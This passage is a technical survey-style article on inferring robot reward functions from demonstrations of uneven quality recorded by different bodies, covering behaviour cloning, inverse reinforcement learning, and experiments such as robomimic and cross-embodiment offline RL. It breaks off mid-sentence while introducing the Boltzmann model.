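# Learning reward functions from mixed-quality demonstrations across robot embodiments

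## Learning one reward from many robot bodies and uneven demonstrations

Reward learning from demonstrations is a way to teach robots. Engineers collect recordings of a task, called *demonstrations*, and infer from them a rule that scores how well the task is going. A robot then practises until it scores highly. The demonstrations may show people, robots or both, and are often plain video with no record of the commands that moved the arm or hand.

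A robot learning a task from recorded demonstrations may have a body unlike any in the recordings, and the demonstrations may be clumsy, slow, half finished or failed. Most research addresses only one of these problems. Work on differing bodies has mainly used near-perfect demonstrations, while work on imperfect demonstrations has mainly kept to a single body. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) addressed both problems together and formally stated the joint problem in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*.

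### States, actions, policies and rewards

At any moment a robot is in some *state*. For a robot that sweeps blocks across a floor, the state includes where the robot is, which way it faces and where the blocks are. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or turning, and the state changes. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions. A *reward function* scores states, and sometimes actions, by how well they serve the task. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

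The usual formal frame for all this is the Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions; $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; $R$ is the reward function; and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

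$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state.

A robot can learn from demonstrations without a reward function. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. For each recorded state, the policy predicts an action, and training reduces the difference between that action and the one the demonstrator took. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally, so the recorded action is the correct one.

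*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour from a given reward. A robot can then train on the inferred reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who developed early algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the input as "observed, optimal behavior". In their survey, Arora and Doshi also assume that the observed agent follows an optimal policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still describe a single optimal demonstrator as the typical assumption, even though robot data often come from several operators of uneven skill.

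### Why a reward can move between bodies when actions cannot

An agent's *embodiment* is its physical form: its shape, size, actuators, possible actions and the dynamics that result. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, also include sensing and low-level control. By their definition, even two robots of the same design differ in embodiment because of manufacturing tolerances, payloads and calibration, and a single robot's embodiment changes as its actuators wear.

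A copied action may still be roughly right when differences of that sort are small, but when they are large, the robot has no corresponding action to copy. Zakka and Zeng (2022), in *Robot See, Robot Do*, give the example of moving pens from one container to another. A human hand gathers all the pens and carries them across together, while a two-fingered gripper has to take them one at a time, so no single gripper movement corresponds to the hand's scoop. Video demonstrations also contain no record of the actions, and recovering them is only a partial solution. *X-Diffusion* (2025) uses calibrated cameras to express human hand movements in the same terms as a robot's, but finds that the resulting actions are often physically infeasible for the robot.

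The hand and the gripper have the same effect on the pens. In the notation above, the robot's body affects $A$, the actions it can take, and $T$, the consequences of those actions. The reward $R$ can be independent of both if it scores the state of the task and ignores the motion of whoever is doing it. A reward that rises as pens move from the table to the cup is as valid for a gripper as for a hand. The new robot uses this reward to find its own way of moving the pens.

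Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a slight change in the environment, even in how noisy the consequences of actions are, can make a policy useless because a policy is a fixed set of responses. The reward function stays the same because the definition of success hasn't changed. This general argument applies to the true reward. A reward inferred from recordings may partly reflect the demonstrator's dynamics, as Fu and colleagues showed in 2017, so its transfer should be tested rather than assumed.

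The practical reason to pool data across bodies is that data for any one robot are scarce. In *EgoX* (2026), pretraining a manipulation policy on recordings of people and several robots raised mean task progress across 13 task-robot pairs to 0.80, from 0.63 when training from scratch. Every version of the policy also trained on demonstrations of the target task by the target robot, so the gain shows that experience from other bodies is a useful supplement but doesn't show that a robot can learn from it alone.

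### The formal problem

Mattson and colleagues pose a stronger problem, which starts with a task $T$ (the letter now stands for the task) and a dataset of videos $D = \{v_0, v_1, \ldots, v_i\}$. Each video is a sequence of frames, $v_i = \{v_i^0, v_i^1, \ldots, v_i^j\}$, and contains no actions. The dataset is *mixed-embodiment* if it shows more than one kind of body, and *mixed-quality* if the agent is not guaranteed to reach the goal by the end of every video. They ask whether a program can learn, from $D$ alone, an approximation $\hat{r}$ of the true reward function that does not depend on the body, and whether a robot whose body does not appear in $D$ can then accomplish $T$ by reinforcement learning on $\hat{r}$.

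The second question is the harder test because practice takes a robot into situations that no demonstrator recorded, where a reward that fits every video in the dataset can still be badly wrong. Reinforcement learning will find these errors, since it searches for behavior that scores highly.

The setting comes from *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), which trains an image encoder to align videos of different bodies and scores each frame by its distance from the finished task. *XIRL* defines its dataset as videos that each show an agent "successfully performing" the task. Mattson and colleagues use almost the same definition but drop "successfully", so the learner must handle videos of unknown quality. The methods they try use extra human judgements about which videos are better.

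### The sweeping task

Both groups work with X-MAGICAL, a simulated benchmark that Zakka and colleagues built for comparing bodies. Its task is a flat, two-dimensional version of sweeping a floor. Three blocks of debris lie at random positions, and the agent has to push them into a pink zone at the top of the workspace. The true reward at each step is the share of blocks inside the zone $G$:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}\{d_i \in G\}$$

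where $d_i$ is the position of block $i$. It can take only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an agent that has yet to deliver its first block gets no hint that it is getting warmer.

Four bodies attempt the task. Three are sticks that differ only in length, and the fourth is a round gripper with two arms. All of them can drive forwards and backwards and rotate, and the gripper can also open and close its arms. At each step, the policy receives a list of 16 numbers describing positions, orientation and distances, stacked with the previous two lists so that speeds can be inferred. A learned reward has to work from pictures taken from directly above.

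To make demonstrations, Zakka and colleagues trained a policy for each body on the true reward and recorded it, discarding failures until they had 1,000 successes per body. The demonstrators are therefore programs rather than people, and their competence is about as well controlled as it could be, but they still differ a great deal in how long they take to finish the task.

| Embodiment | Actions | Mean demonstration length (steps) | The same in seconds, at 8 steps a second | Practice steps used in reinforcement learning |
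|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | drive, rotate | 48.0 | 6.0 | 75,000 |
| Medium stick | drive, rotate | 59.9 | 7.5 | 225,000 |
| Short stick | drive, rotate | 81.7 | 10.2 | 500,000 |
| Gripper | drive, rotate, grip | 110.8 | 13.9 | 500,000 |

The long stick can clear all three blocks in one sweep. The short stick has to go back and forth, and the gripper often fetches blocks one at a time, so it also covers much more of the floor. (The gripper's average exceeds the 100 steps that Zakka and colleagues allow it per attempt in reinforcement learning, so the recordings presumably ran under a looser limit.) The last column gives a rough idea of how many steps trial and error takes. Half a million steps would be more than 17 hours of continuous sweeping in real time, even though the task has only three blocks and essentially no walls.

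### Four ways a demonstration can fall short

"Imperfect" covers several different faults, and they do not respond to the same remedies.

Some errors are random, as when a demonstrator mostly does the right thing but occasionally slips in no particular pattern. Mattson and colleagues created mixed-quality data with this kind of error by taking competent policies for the X-MAGICAL bodies and adding increasing amounts of randomness to the choice of action. The resulting recordings ranged from all three blocks delivered to none.

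Other demonstrations never complete the task. Zakka and colleagues filmed the pen task with real tools, and in one of their failed runs a mechanical grabber moves the pens successfully for most of the video, then drops them outside the glass at the end. Nearly all of the recording looks like a good demonstration, so labeling the whole video a failure would be correct but would misdescribe most of its frames.

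A third fault is slowness, which can spoil a demonstration even when every step succeeds. People often record robot data by *teleoperation*, steering the robot remotely through a controller or headset, and the interface slows them down. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) reports that on a simple tabletop task, an expert operator took about 28 per cent longer through the robot than a person working directly by hand, and a non-expert added a further 61 per cent. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed that even collectors with over 100 hours of experience could not move the robot's arms as fluently as their own. They attribute this to obstructed views, the missing sense of touch, delays in the equipment, and the mismatch between human and robot arms. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues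 (2026) say that the pace of such a recording often reflects the operator more than the task.

Demonstrators can also make systematic errors, which consistently go in the same direction. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) traces these errors to false beliefs about physics. For instance, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, and someone who does so while steering a heavy arm will brake too late and overshoot. These actions are sensible given what the person believes, even though they work poorly in the real world. Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, and used each player's moves to estimate the physics that player seemed to assume. The estimated physics explained the players' actions better than the game's actual physics did.

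Collecting more demonstrations averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct systematic ones, such as a misjudgement that every operator shares. The bias may also change over time. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) treats an operator's understanding of the robot as changing with experience, which suggests that recordings from an operator's first day and tenth day may be wrong in different ways.

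The four faults also overlap, since failure to finish can result from any of the other three. Some are easier to see on video than others. The last frame is usually enough to show that a block is still outside the zone, but it cannot show whether a successful run was needlessly slow. To judge that, a viewer has to know what the robot body on screen was capable of.

### Optimal for which body?

Suppose a video shows three blocks arriving in the zone after 110 steps. This is typical for a gripper using a policy trained on the true reward, but a long stick usually takes less than half that time, so if the agent is a stick, something went wrong. The reward function is the same in both cases, but $A$ and $T$ differ, and an optimal policy is optimal only for a given $A$ and $T$. A *near-optimal demonstration* is therefore one that completes the task about as well as the demonstrator's embodiment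 allows.

The spread in completion times is at least as wide outside simulation. In Zakka and colleagues' pen recordings, a five-fingered hand took 10.8 seconds on average, and a pair of quick-grip clamps took 38.1. Sometimes the best method also differs between robots. In Ai and colleagues' example of unfolding a garment, one robot may do well to shake it out, while another moves too slowly to do that and should unfold it slowly, in sequence. A perfect demonstration of shaking shows the second robot what the result should look like, but not how it can get there.

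Uneven demonstration quality and differences between robot bodies are hard to treat separately, because a slow video may show either a poor demonstrator or a robot whose body allows no faster way to do the task. A program given only video frames must either distinguish these cases or learn a reward that does not depend on the difference.

There is some direct evidence that combining many robot bodies with uneven demonstrations causes problems of its own. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compares policies trained on many robots' recordings with policies trained on each robot's recordings alone. The shared policies did just as well when trained on expert data, but worse on average when the data included many suboptimal runs. With the suboptimal data, several four-legged robots still gained substantially from shared training, while two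 humanoids, the Unitree H1 and G1, did much worse. This may be partly because the dataset contained few bodies similar to theirs. The experiment trained policies from recorded data and did not infer rewards from video, so it bears on reward learning only by analogy.

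## How human demonstrations fall short, and what copying them does to a robot policy

Behaviour cloning gives the most direct measure of how much demonstrations of uneven quality harm a policy, because the robot copies the recordings without first inferring a reward. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected demonstrations from operators of known skill and trained policies on them. Their dataset, robomimic, is still in use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for robot arms, was trained on 900 of its demonstrations.

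### Six operators and one robot arm

Six people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching the scene in a browser. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Each operator recorded 50 demonstrations of every single-arm task, for a multi-operator set of 300 per task. For comparison, one experienced operator recorded 200. In the easiest task, the arm lifts a cube. In others, it moves a drinks can between bins or, in a harder task, fits a square nut over a peg.

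Plain behaviour cloning lifted the cube every time, whether trained on the single expert's data or the multi-operator data. On the can task, success fell from 95.3 per cent with the expert's data to 86.0 per cent with the multi-operator data, and on the nut task it fell from 78.7 to 52.7 per cent, even though the multi-operator set was 50 per cent larger. The six operators differed in habits as well as skill, so Mandlekar and colleagues also trained separate policies on the 100 demonstrations from each pair of operators.

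| Operators | Can: mean length (steps) | Can: plain cloning | Can: cloning with memory | Nut: mean length (steps) | Nut: plain cloning | Nut: cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 143 | 83.3% | 99.3% | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Adequate | 181 | 72.0% | 95.3% | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Inexperienced | 304 | 56.7% | 92.0% | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

"Memory" here means a recurrent network, which uses information from earlier steps as well as the current one. It nearly closes the gap between operators on the can task but leaves a 27-point gap on the nut task, where precision matters more.

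These figures are optimistic because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy in the simulator at many points in its training and reported the best result. Testing that many versions on a physical robot is impractical, so researchers usually keep the one that best predicts the demonstrator's actions on recordings left out of training. Policies chosen this way, or taken from the end of training, did between 10 and 100 per cent worse. How accurately a policy copies the demonstrator is evidently a poor guide to whether the robot will do the task.

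Adding the inexperienced operators' recordings to the experienced operators' nut demonstrations lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent but raised that of cloning with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent.

### What a policy learns from a mixture

The simplest form of behaviour cloning minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, averaged over every recorded state $s$ and action $a$ in the dataset $D$:

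$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2$$

For any one state, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of the actions that demonstrators took there. If those actions differ only by small random errors, the average is better than most of the individual recordings, but if the demonstrators did different things, it may be an action that none of them took.

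Suppose a wheeled robot is heading straight for a post and must turn at least 20 degrees to miss it. Half the demonstrators turn 30 degrees left, written as $-30$, and half turn 30 degrees right. A policy that turns by $u$ degrees has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u+30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u-30)^2 = u^2 + 900,$$

which is smallest at $u = 0$. The policy drives into the post, although every demonstration it learned from was faultless. An uneven split helps less than one might expect. If 70 per cent of the demonstrators go left, the average is a 12-degree turn, which still hits the post. More than five-sixths of them have to choose the same side before the copy gets past.

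A policy that outputs a probability distribution over actions avoids this crash because it can put probability on each side of the post and none in the middle. The cloning policies with memory in robomimic predicted such a distribution as a mixture of bell curves. When Mandlekar and colleagues made those policies output a single action instead, performance on the multi-operator data dropped significantly, including by 58 per cent on a two-armed task.

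Predicting a distribution fixes the averaging but leaves the policy with no way to prefer good actions. Training now maximises the probability of the recorded actions, and the best possible solution reproduces their frequencies:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a|s)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the behaviour of demonstrator $i$, and $w_i(s)$ is that demonstrator's share of the recorded frames in state $s$. The formula does not account for whether an action worked. Slower demonstrators also get more weight because they record more frames. In the can task, each pair of operators supplied a third of the demonstrations, but judging by the demonstration lengths in the table, the inexperienced pair supplied 48 per cent of the frames and the experienced pair 23 per cent.

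Mandlekar and colleagues tested the effect of including failed demonstrations in a task that involves placing a can in a bin. From each of 100 starting positions, an experienced operator recorded one run that placed the can in the bin and one that threw it out of the workspace. The two runs begin alike and diverge after the grasp, so a policy that reproduced each outcome as often as it appears in the data would succeed half the time. Plain cloning succeeded 64 per cent of the time, and cloning with memory 70 per cent. With 100 good demonstrations and no failures, cloning with memory is nearly perfect.

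### How small errors grow

Even a policy that copies well makes occasional mistakes, and each mistake can lead to more. For example, if a gripper drifts a centimetre to one side, the policy receives a view that is in none of the demonstrations. Its output for that view is unreliable and may push the gripper further off, producing views even less like the demonstrations. This mismatch between the training states and the states a policy reaches by itself is usually called *covariate shift*.

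Copying errors do more damage in longer tasks. Suppose the robot makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never recovers from one. It then completes a run of $T$ steps without a mistake with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, and the expected number of steps spent off course is at most $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which grows with the square of the run's length. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 500, a run as long as the experienced operators' average on the can task has a 75 per cent chance of being free of mistakes, compared with 54 per cent at the inexperienced operators' pace. A policy that copies slow demonstrations is therefore more likely to make a mistake during a run, even when every recorded action is correct.

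Real robots recover from mistakes as badly as this simple model assumes if nobody has shown them how. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies for four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a brush into a cup. With 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 37.5 per cent of attempts from a normal start but never from a botched state, such as a misaligned stack. Another 300 successful demonstrations by people raised success from a normal start to 45 per cent, but the robot still never succeeded from a botched state. Adding 50 recordings of the robot recovering from botched states raised its success from those states to 52.5 per cent.

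A dataset without mistakes also has a weakness, because it contains no examples of recovering from them. Less skilled operators drift off course and correct themselves, and their corrections cover states that experts rarely visit. This may partly explain why, in robomimic, the inexperienced operators' data helped the policies with memory.

### Filtering out the bad demonstrations

Engineers often respond to demonstrations of uneven quality by scoring each one and discarding the worst. This is easier to justify with ordinary users than with robomimic's operators. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, compared robomimic with 300 demonstrations per task from 15 non-experts. Policies given the exact positions of objects succeeded at the can task 31 per cent of the time when trained on the non-experts' data, against 91 per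 cent with robomimic's multi-operator data. With camera images as input, the success rates were 5 and 97 per cent.

Sojib and colleagues then removed half of each dataset, using a score meant to detect jerky motion. Averaged over both tasks and both kinds of input, success with the non-experts' data rose from 25 to 55 per cent. With robomimic, where success was already high, it rose from about 91 to 94 per cent. A rival method, *CUPID* (2025), estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the finished policy's performance. In Sojib and colleagues' tests, its selections did slightly worse on average than no filtering (53 against 58 per cent across all the data). Selecting by the operators' known skill levels gave 72 per cent and the motion score 74, which suggests that an operator's skill level is only a rough guide to the quality of each recording.

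The motion score is harder to interpret. It breaks the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations and adds up the power in all of them. By Parseval's theorem, this total is proportional to the sum of the squared positions, however the power is divided between slow movements and jitter. Unless the score also corrects for length, a longer recording will generally look worse. The filter may therefore work largely by removing slow demonstrations, which would still be useful because robomimic's less skilled operators were also its slowest.

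The same filter helped in a small trial at a retirement facility. Five residents, most in their eighties, each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave by guiding a robot arm. Sojib and colleagues used each person's recordings to fine-tune a general-purpose robot policy. The mean success rate was 15 per cent when they used all the recordings and 38 per cent when they kept only the best-scoring 60 per cent. All five policies improved, but one rose only from 10 to 15 per cent, and each policy was tested in just 20 attempts.

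A filter based on motion cannot catch a mistake made with smooth movements. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven filters by planting known defects in 40 per cent of the demonstrations for a simulated pick-and-place task. One set of defects consisted of shaky movements, detours and recordings cut short. In the other, the gripper opened early and dropped the object on the way to the goal. For each filter, Bedi trained a cloned policy on 150 demonstrations that the filter chose.

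| Training data | Success with shaky or shortened runs | Success with early drops |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Unfiltered mixture | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Best filter for that defect | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| Smoothness filter | 70.0% | 27.3% |

The smoothness filter tended to rate the early drops above the clean runs. Only filters that used the paths of the arm and the object, as well as the commands, could detect the drops, and the best recovered less than half of the lost performance. Bedi's explanation is that random shaking averages out across demonstrations, while an early release is a systematic error. The simulator was very simple and Bedi repeated each training run only three times, so the percentages are rough.

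*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) reports that researchers usually validate filters by how well they detect labelled defects, not by how well the resulting policies perform. Bedi found that two filters detected the early drops about equally well, yet one led to a 48.0 per cent success rate and the other to 37.3 per cent.

### When the demonstrator has a different body

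When data from several bodies are pooled, the demonstrators $i$ in the mixture formula can also disagree because they include people and other robots, whose best actions in the same state may differ even if each performs perfectly. In one pair of tasks recorded for *BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026), people worked about 2 and 3.4 times faster than the robot. People also use both hands and sometimes carry out several tasks at once (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024, *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*).

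*X-Diffusion* treats human motions that a robot cannot execute as a kind of low-quality data. For each of five tasks, its training set contained 5 robot demonstrations and 100 human ones. When the researchers replayed the human motions on the robot arm, about half failed. For example, a person might lift a frying pan by grasping it from the side, but this arm could only grasp it from above. The side grasp works for a person, so the demonstration is low-quality only for the robot that has to copy it.

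The method relies on how a *diffusion policy* works. During training, a program adds random noise to a recorded sequence of actions over many steps, and a network learns to remove it. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to produce a movement. The early, very noisy steps determine the broad outline, such as reaching for the pan and carrying it to the plate, and the last steps determine details such as the angle of the grasp.

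*X-Diffusion* trains a second network to judge whether a noisy action sequence came from a person or from the robot. Easily recognised human motions need a lot of noise before this classifier loses track of their origin, while a human motion that resembles the robot's own needs little. For each human sequence, let $k^*$ be the first noise level at which the classifier gives at least even odds that the robot produced it. The training loss is then

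$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[\ell_k\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{k \ge k^*\}\,\ell_k\big]$$

where $\ell_k$ is the error in removing noise at level $k$. Robot data count at every level, and a human sequence counts only from $k^*$ upwards. A side grasp can therefore teach the robot to go to the pan without teaching it how to hold it.

Discarding human demonstrations that failed on replay worked better than training on everything, and the selective method beat both on all five tasks. Its average success was 16 per cent higher than that of the alternatives. Each task had only ten test runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. The classifier judges where a motion came from, not whether the robot could carry it out. With five robot demonstrations to compare against, it may well hold back feasible human motions that the robot's operator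 happened not to use.

Other ways of separating the task from the body have also helped. Liu and Song paired clips of a person and a robot at the same stage of a task, then trained policies on the pairs. In scenes that appeared only in the human recordings, these policies did 45 per cent better than policies trained on human and robot data without the pairing or the training objective built on it. Ge and colleagues found that 300 human recovery recordings raised the robot's recovery rate only to 8.8 per cent when it had no recovery data of its own. Adding 50 robot recoveries and simply pooling the data raised the rate to 71.2 per cent. With the same recordings, taking only the timing and size of each correction from the human data, and its direction from the robot data, raised it to 85 per cent.

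### Sixteen robots pulling one policy in different directions

In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Haruki Abe and colleagues examined the training process to see why sharing a policy between robots fails when the data are poor. They used 16 simulated walking robots, of which nine have four legs, six have two and one has six. Each robot has datasets of a million steps, taken from policies trained to walk forwards or backwards. The "expert" data come from fully trained policies, the "replay" data from the whole course of training, and the "70 per cent suboptimal" data mostly from early in training.

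*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from recorded data alone, using rewards stored with each step. The version tested here, implicit Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking an action and the value $V(s)$ of being in a state. It then clones the recorded actions with unequal weights. For robot $\tau$, the policy's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_\tau}\big[w(s,a)\log \pi(a|s)\big], \qquad w(s,a) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

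so that actions with better prospects count for more. In this formula $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favour them.

Each robot's data produce a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the shared network to reduce that robot's loss. Abe and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of every pair of robots. If the cosine of the angle is negative, a small step along one robot's gradient increases the other's loss. Such conflicts became more common as the share of suboptimal data rose from zero to 30 and then 70 per cent, and as the group grew from three similar four-legged robots to all nine four-legged robots and then to all 16 robots.

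On the 70 per cent suboptimal data, sharing a policy cut the humanoid Unitree G1's return from 78.9 to 0.9, while the four-legged Unitree Go2's rose from 13.8 to 52.4.

Abe and colleagues attribute these losses to gradient conflict, citing a correlation of 0.815 between how much a robot gained from sharing and how well its gradient agreed with the other robots' gradients. But they calculated the correlation only from robots whose return changed by more than 10 points, and their results show six of those. ANYmal B, a four-legged robot, had the worst agreement of all 16 robots but lost almost nothing, so conflict cannot be the whole explanation.

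Their remedy tests this more directly. They describe each robot as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, measure how far apart the graphs are, and sort the robots into fixed groups of similar build. Training then updates the policy for one group at a time. The table gives the average return over all 16 robots.

| Dataset | Cloning | Cloning with groups | Offline RL | Offline RL with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
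| Expert, forwards | 63.3 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| Expert, backwards | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Replay, forwards | 49.7 | 51.9 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Replay, backwards | 42.9 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 57.6 |
| 70% suboptimal, forwards | 30.5 | 43.0 | 36.6 | 51.2 |
| 70% suboptimal, backwards | 41.4 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 49.6 |

Grouping makes a large difference with poor data but almost none with expert data. The choice of groups also matters. On the forward suboptimal data, groups based on the graphs raised the return by 38 per cent, random groups raised it by 3 per cent, and an intuitive split based mainly on the number of legs lowered it by 8 per cent. Nearly half of the 38 per cent gain came from updating the policy more often, which is a side effect of training group by group. When Abe and colleagues gave the ungrouped method the same number of updates, its return rose from 37.6 to 44.2, compared with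 52.0 for the graph-based groups.

Fixed groups cannot adapt as the conflicts change during training. In *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fakhari Zavareh, Ma and colleagues (2026) proposed regrouping the robots periodically, using both their build and their current gradients. Every robot then contributes to every group's update, with less weight the farther it is from the group's members.

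On the forward suboptimal data, this soft grouping averaged 52.8, against 48.3 for fixed groups in the same test, and varied less between training runs. The evidence for an improvement is modest because each average comes from five runs and the fixed-group runs had a standard deviation of 5.9. The researchers also compared 31 configurations, which makes it more likely that one did well by chance. Soft grouping did not improve results on expert or replay data.

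On the suboptimal data, the two-legged Cassie and the six-legged robot earned returns below 2 under every method for which Fakhari Zavareh and colleagues reported per-robot results. On replay data, the same two robots earned between 72 and 82. Better grouping does not seem to make up for what their suboptimal data lack.

### Poor data are useful when something scores them

Setting every weight $w(s,a)$ to 1 in the loss above gives ordinary behaviour cloning. The policy learns to favour good steps over bad ones only through these weights, which come from $Q$ and $V$. The algorithm can estimate $Q$ and $V$ only because every recorded step has a reward.

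Without groups, offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, beat cloning on both replay datasets and the forward suboptimal dataset but did worse on the backward suboptimal dataset. With groups, it matched or beat cloning on all six datasets. Cloning with groups also beat offline reinforcement learning without groups on both suboptimal datasets, so handling the differences between bodies mattered at least as much as having rewards on those two datasets.

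Human demonstrations have proved harder for offline methods that learn from rewards. In robomimic, the algorithms received a simple reward for completing the task. On demonstrations of the can task from partly trained robot policies, an offline method called BCQ succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 per cent for plain cloning. On the six operators' demonstrations of the same task, BCQ succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time and cloning 86.0 per cent. BCQ reached only 44.7 per cent on the paired successes and failures, even though the reward marked exactly which runs had worked. BCQ dates from 2019, but its results show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a learner will use it well.

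In all these experiments, the simulator supplied the reward. For the walking robots, the reward combines more than ten terms, including speed, torque, collisions and gait symmetry, with coefficients set separately for each robot. A video of someone moving pens into a cup includes no reward, so a robot learning from it needs one inferred from the demonstrations, including the bad ones.

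## How inverse reinforcement learning relies on a near-optimal demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. Most methods use a very simple one, assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally or does so apart from random mistakes. Either assumption can lead to a wrong reward, even when the demonstrator and the learner have the same body.

### Rewards that make a demonstration optimal

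The original formulation, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from a demonstrated policy $\pi$ and characterises every reward under which $\pi$ is optimal. Suppose the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. The policy is optimal if no other action in any state has better prospects. The reward for being in $s$ is the same whatever the robot does next, so it drops out of the comparison. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives the condition that remains:

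$$\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

The demonstrator's action must lead to states whose average value $V^\pi$ is at least as high as for any other action. Since $V^\pi$ is a weighted sum of rewards, each alternative action in each state gives one linear inequality that $R$ must satisfy.

Many reward functions make the demonstrated policy optimal. A reward of zero in every state works because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling a reward function that works gives another that also works. So does *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any assignment of numbers to states. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy.

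*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that two rewards can also agree on the best policy and rank all the others differently. Recordings of flawless sweeping therefore don't reveal whether leaving one block outside the zone is nearly as good as success or nearly as bad as leaving all three. This matters because a robot that learns by trial and error spends much of its practice among such failures.

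Early algorithms had to choose among the candidate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the usual choice as the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This method relies on the demonstrator's skill both in the inequalities and in the choice among candidates. A 2006 refinement allowed some other policies to beat the demonstrator, but minimized the largest margin by which any did so.

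Zakka and colleagues recorded a grabber dropping pens outside the glass, which violates the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal. If the algorithm assumes the drop was optimal, its inequalities require pens on the table to be worth at least as much as pens in the glass. The true reward doesn't meet that condition, so the algorithm has to return a wrong reward or an uninformative one, such as zero everywhere.

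Some IRL methods avoid the problem of identifying the true reward by promising less. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. They guarantee only that the learned policy will perform about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, write this goal as a game:

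$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r} \; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)$$

Here $J(\pi, r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The learner looks for a policy that falls as little as possible behind the demonstrator under the reward function that makes the gap largest. If the demonstrator usually delivers two blocks out of three, a learner that does the same has met this objective.

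A wrong reward may be harmless for imitation of this kind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast such imitation with uses in which the reward has to capture what the demonstrator wants. Training a different robot is one of those uses, because the new robot can't simply copy the demonstrator's movements when the reward is wrong.

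### Allowing for mistakes

Real demonstrators don't repeat the same action every time, so later methods replaced strict optimality with probabilities. In the *Boltzmann model*, a demonstrator in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

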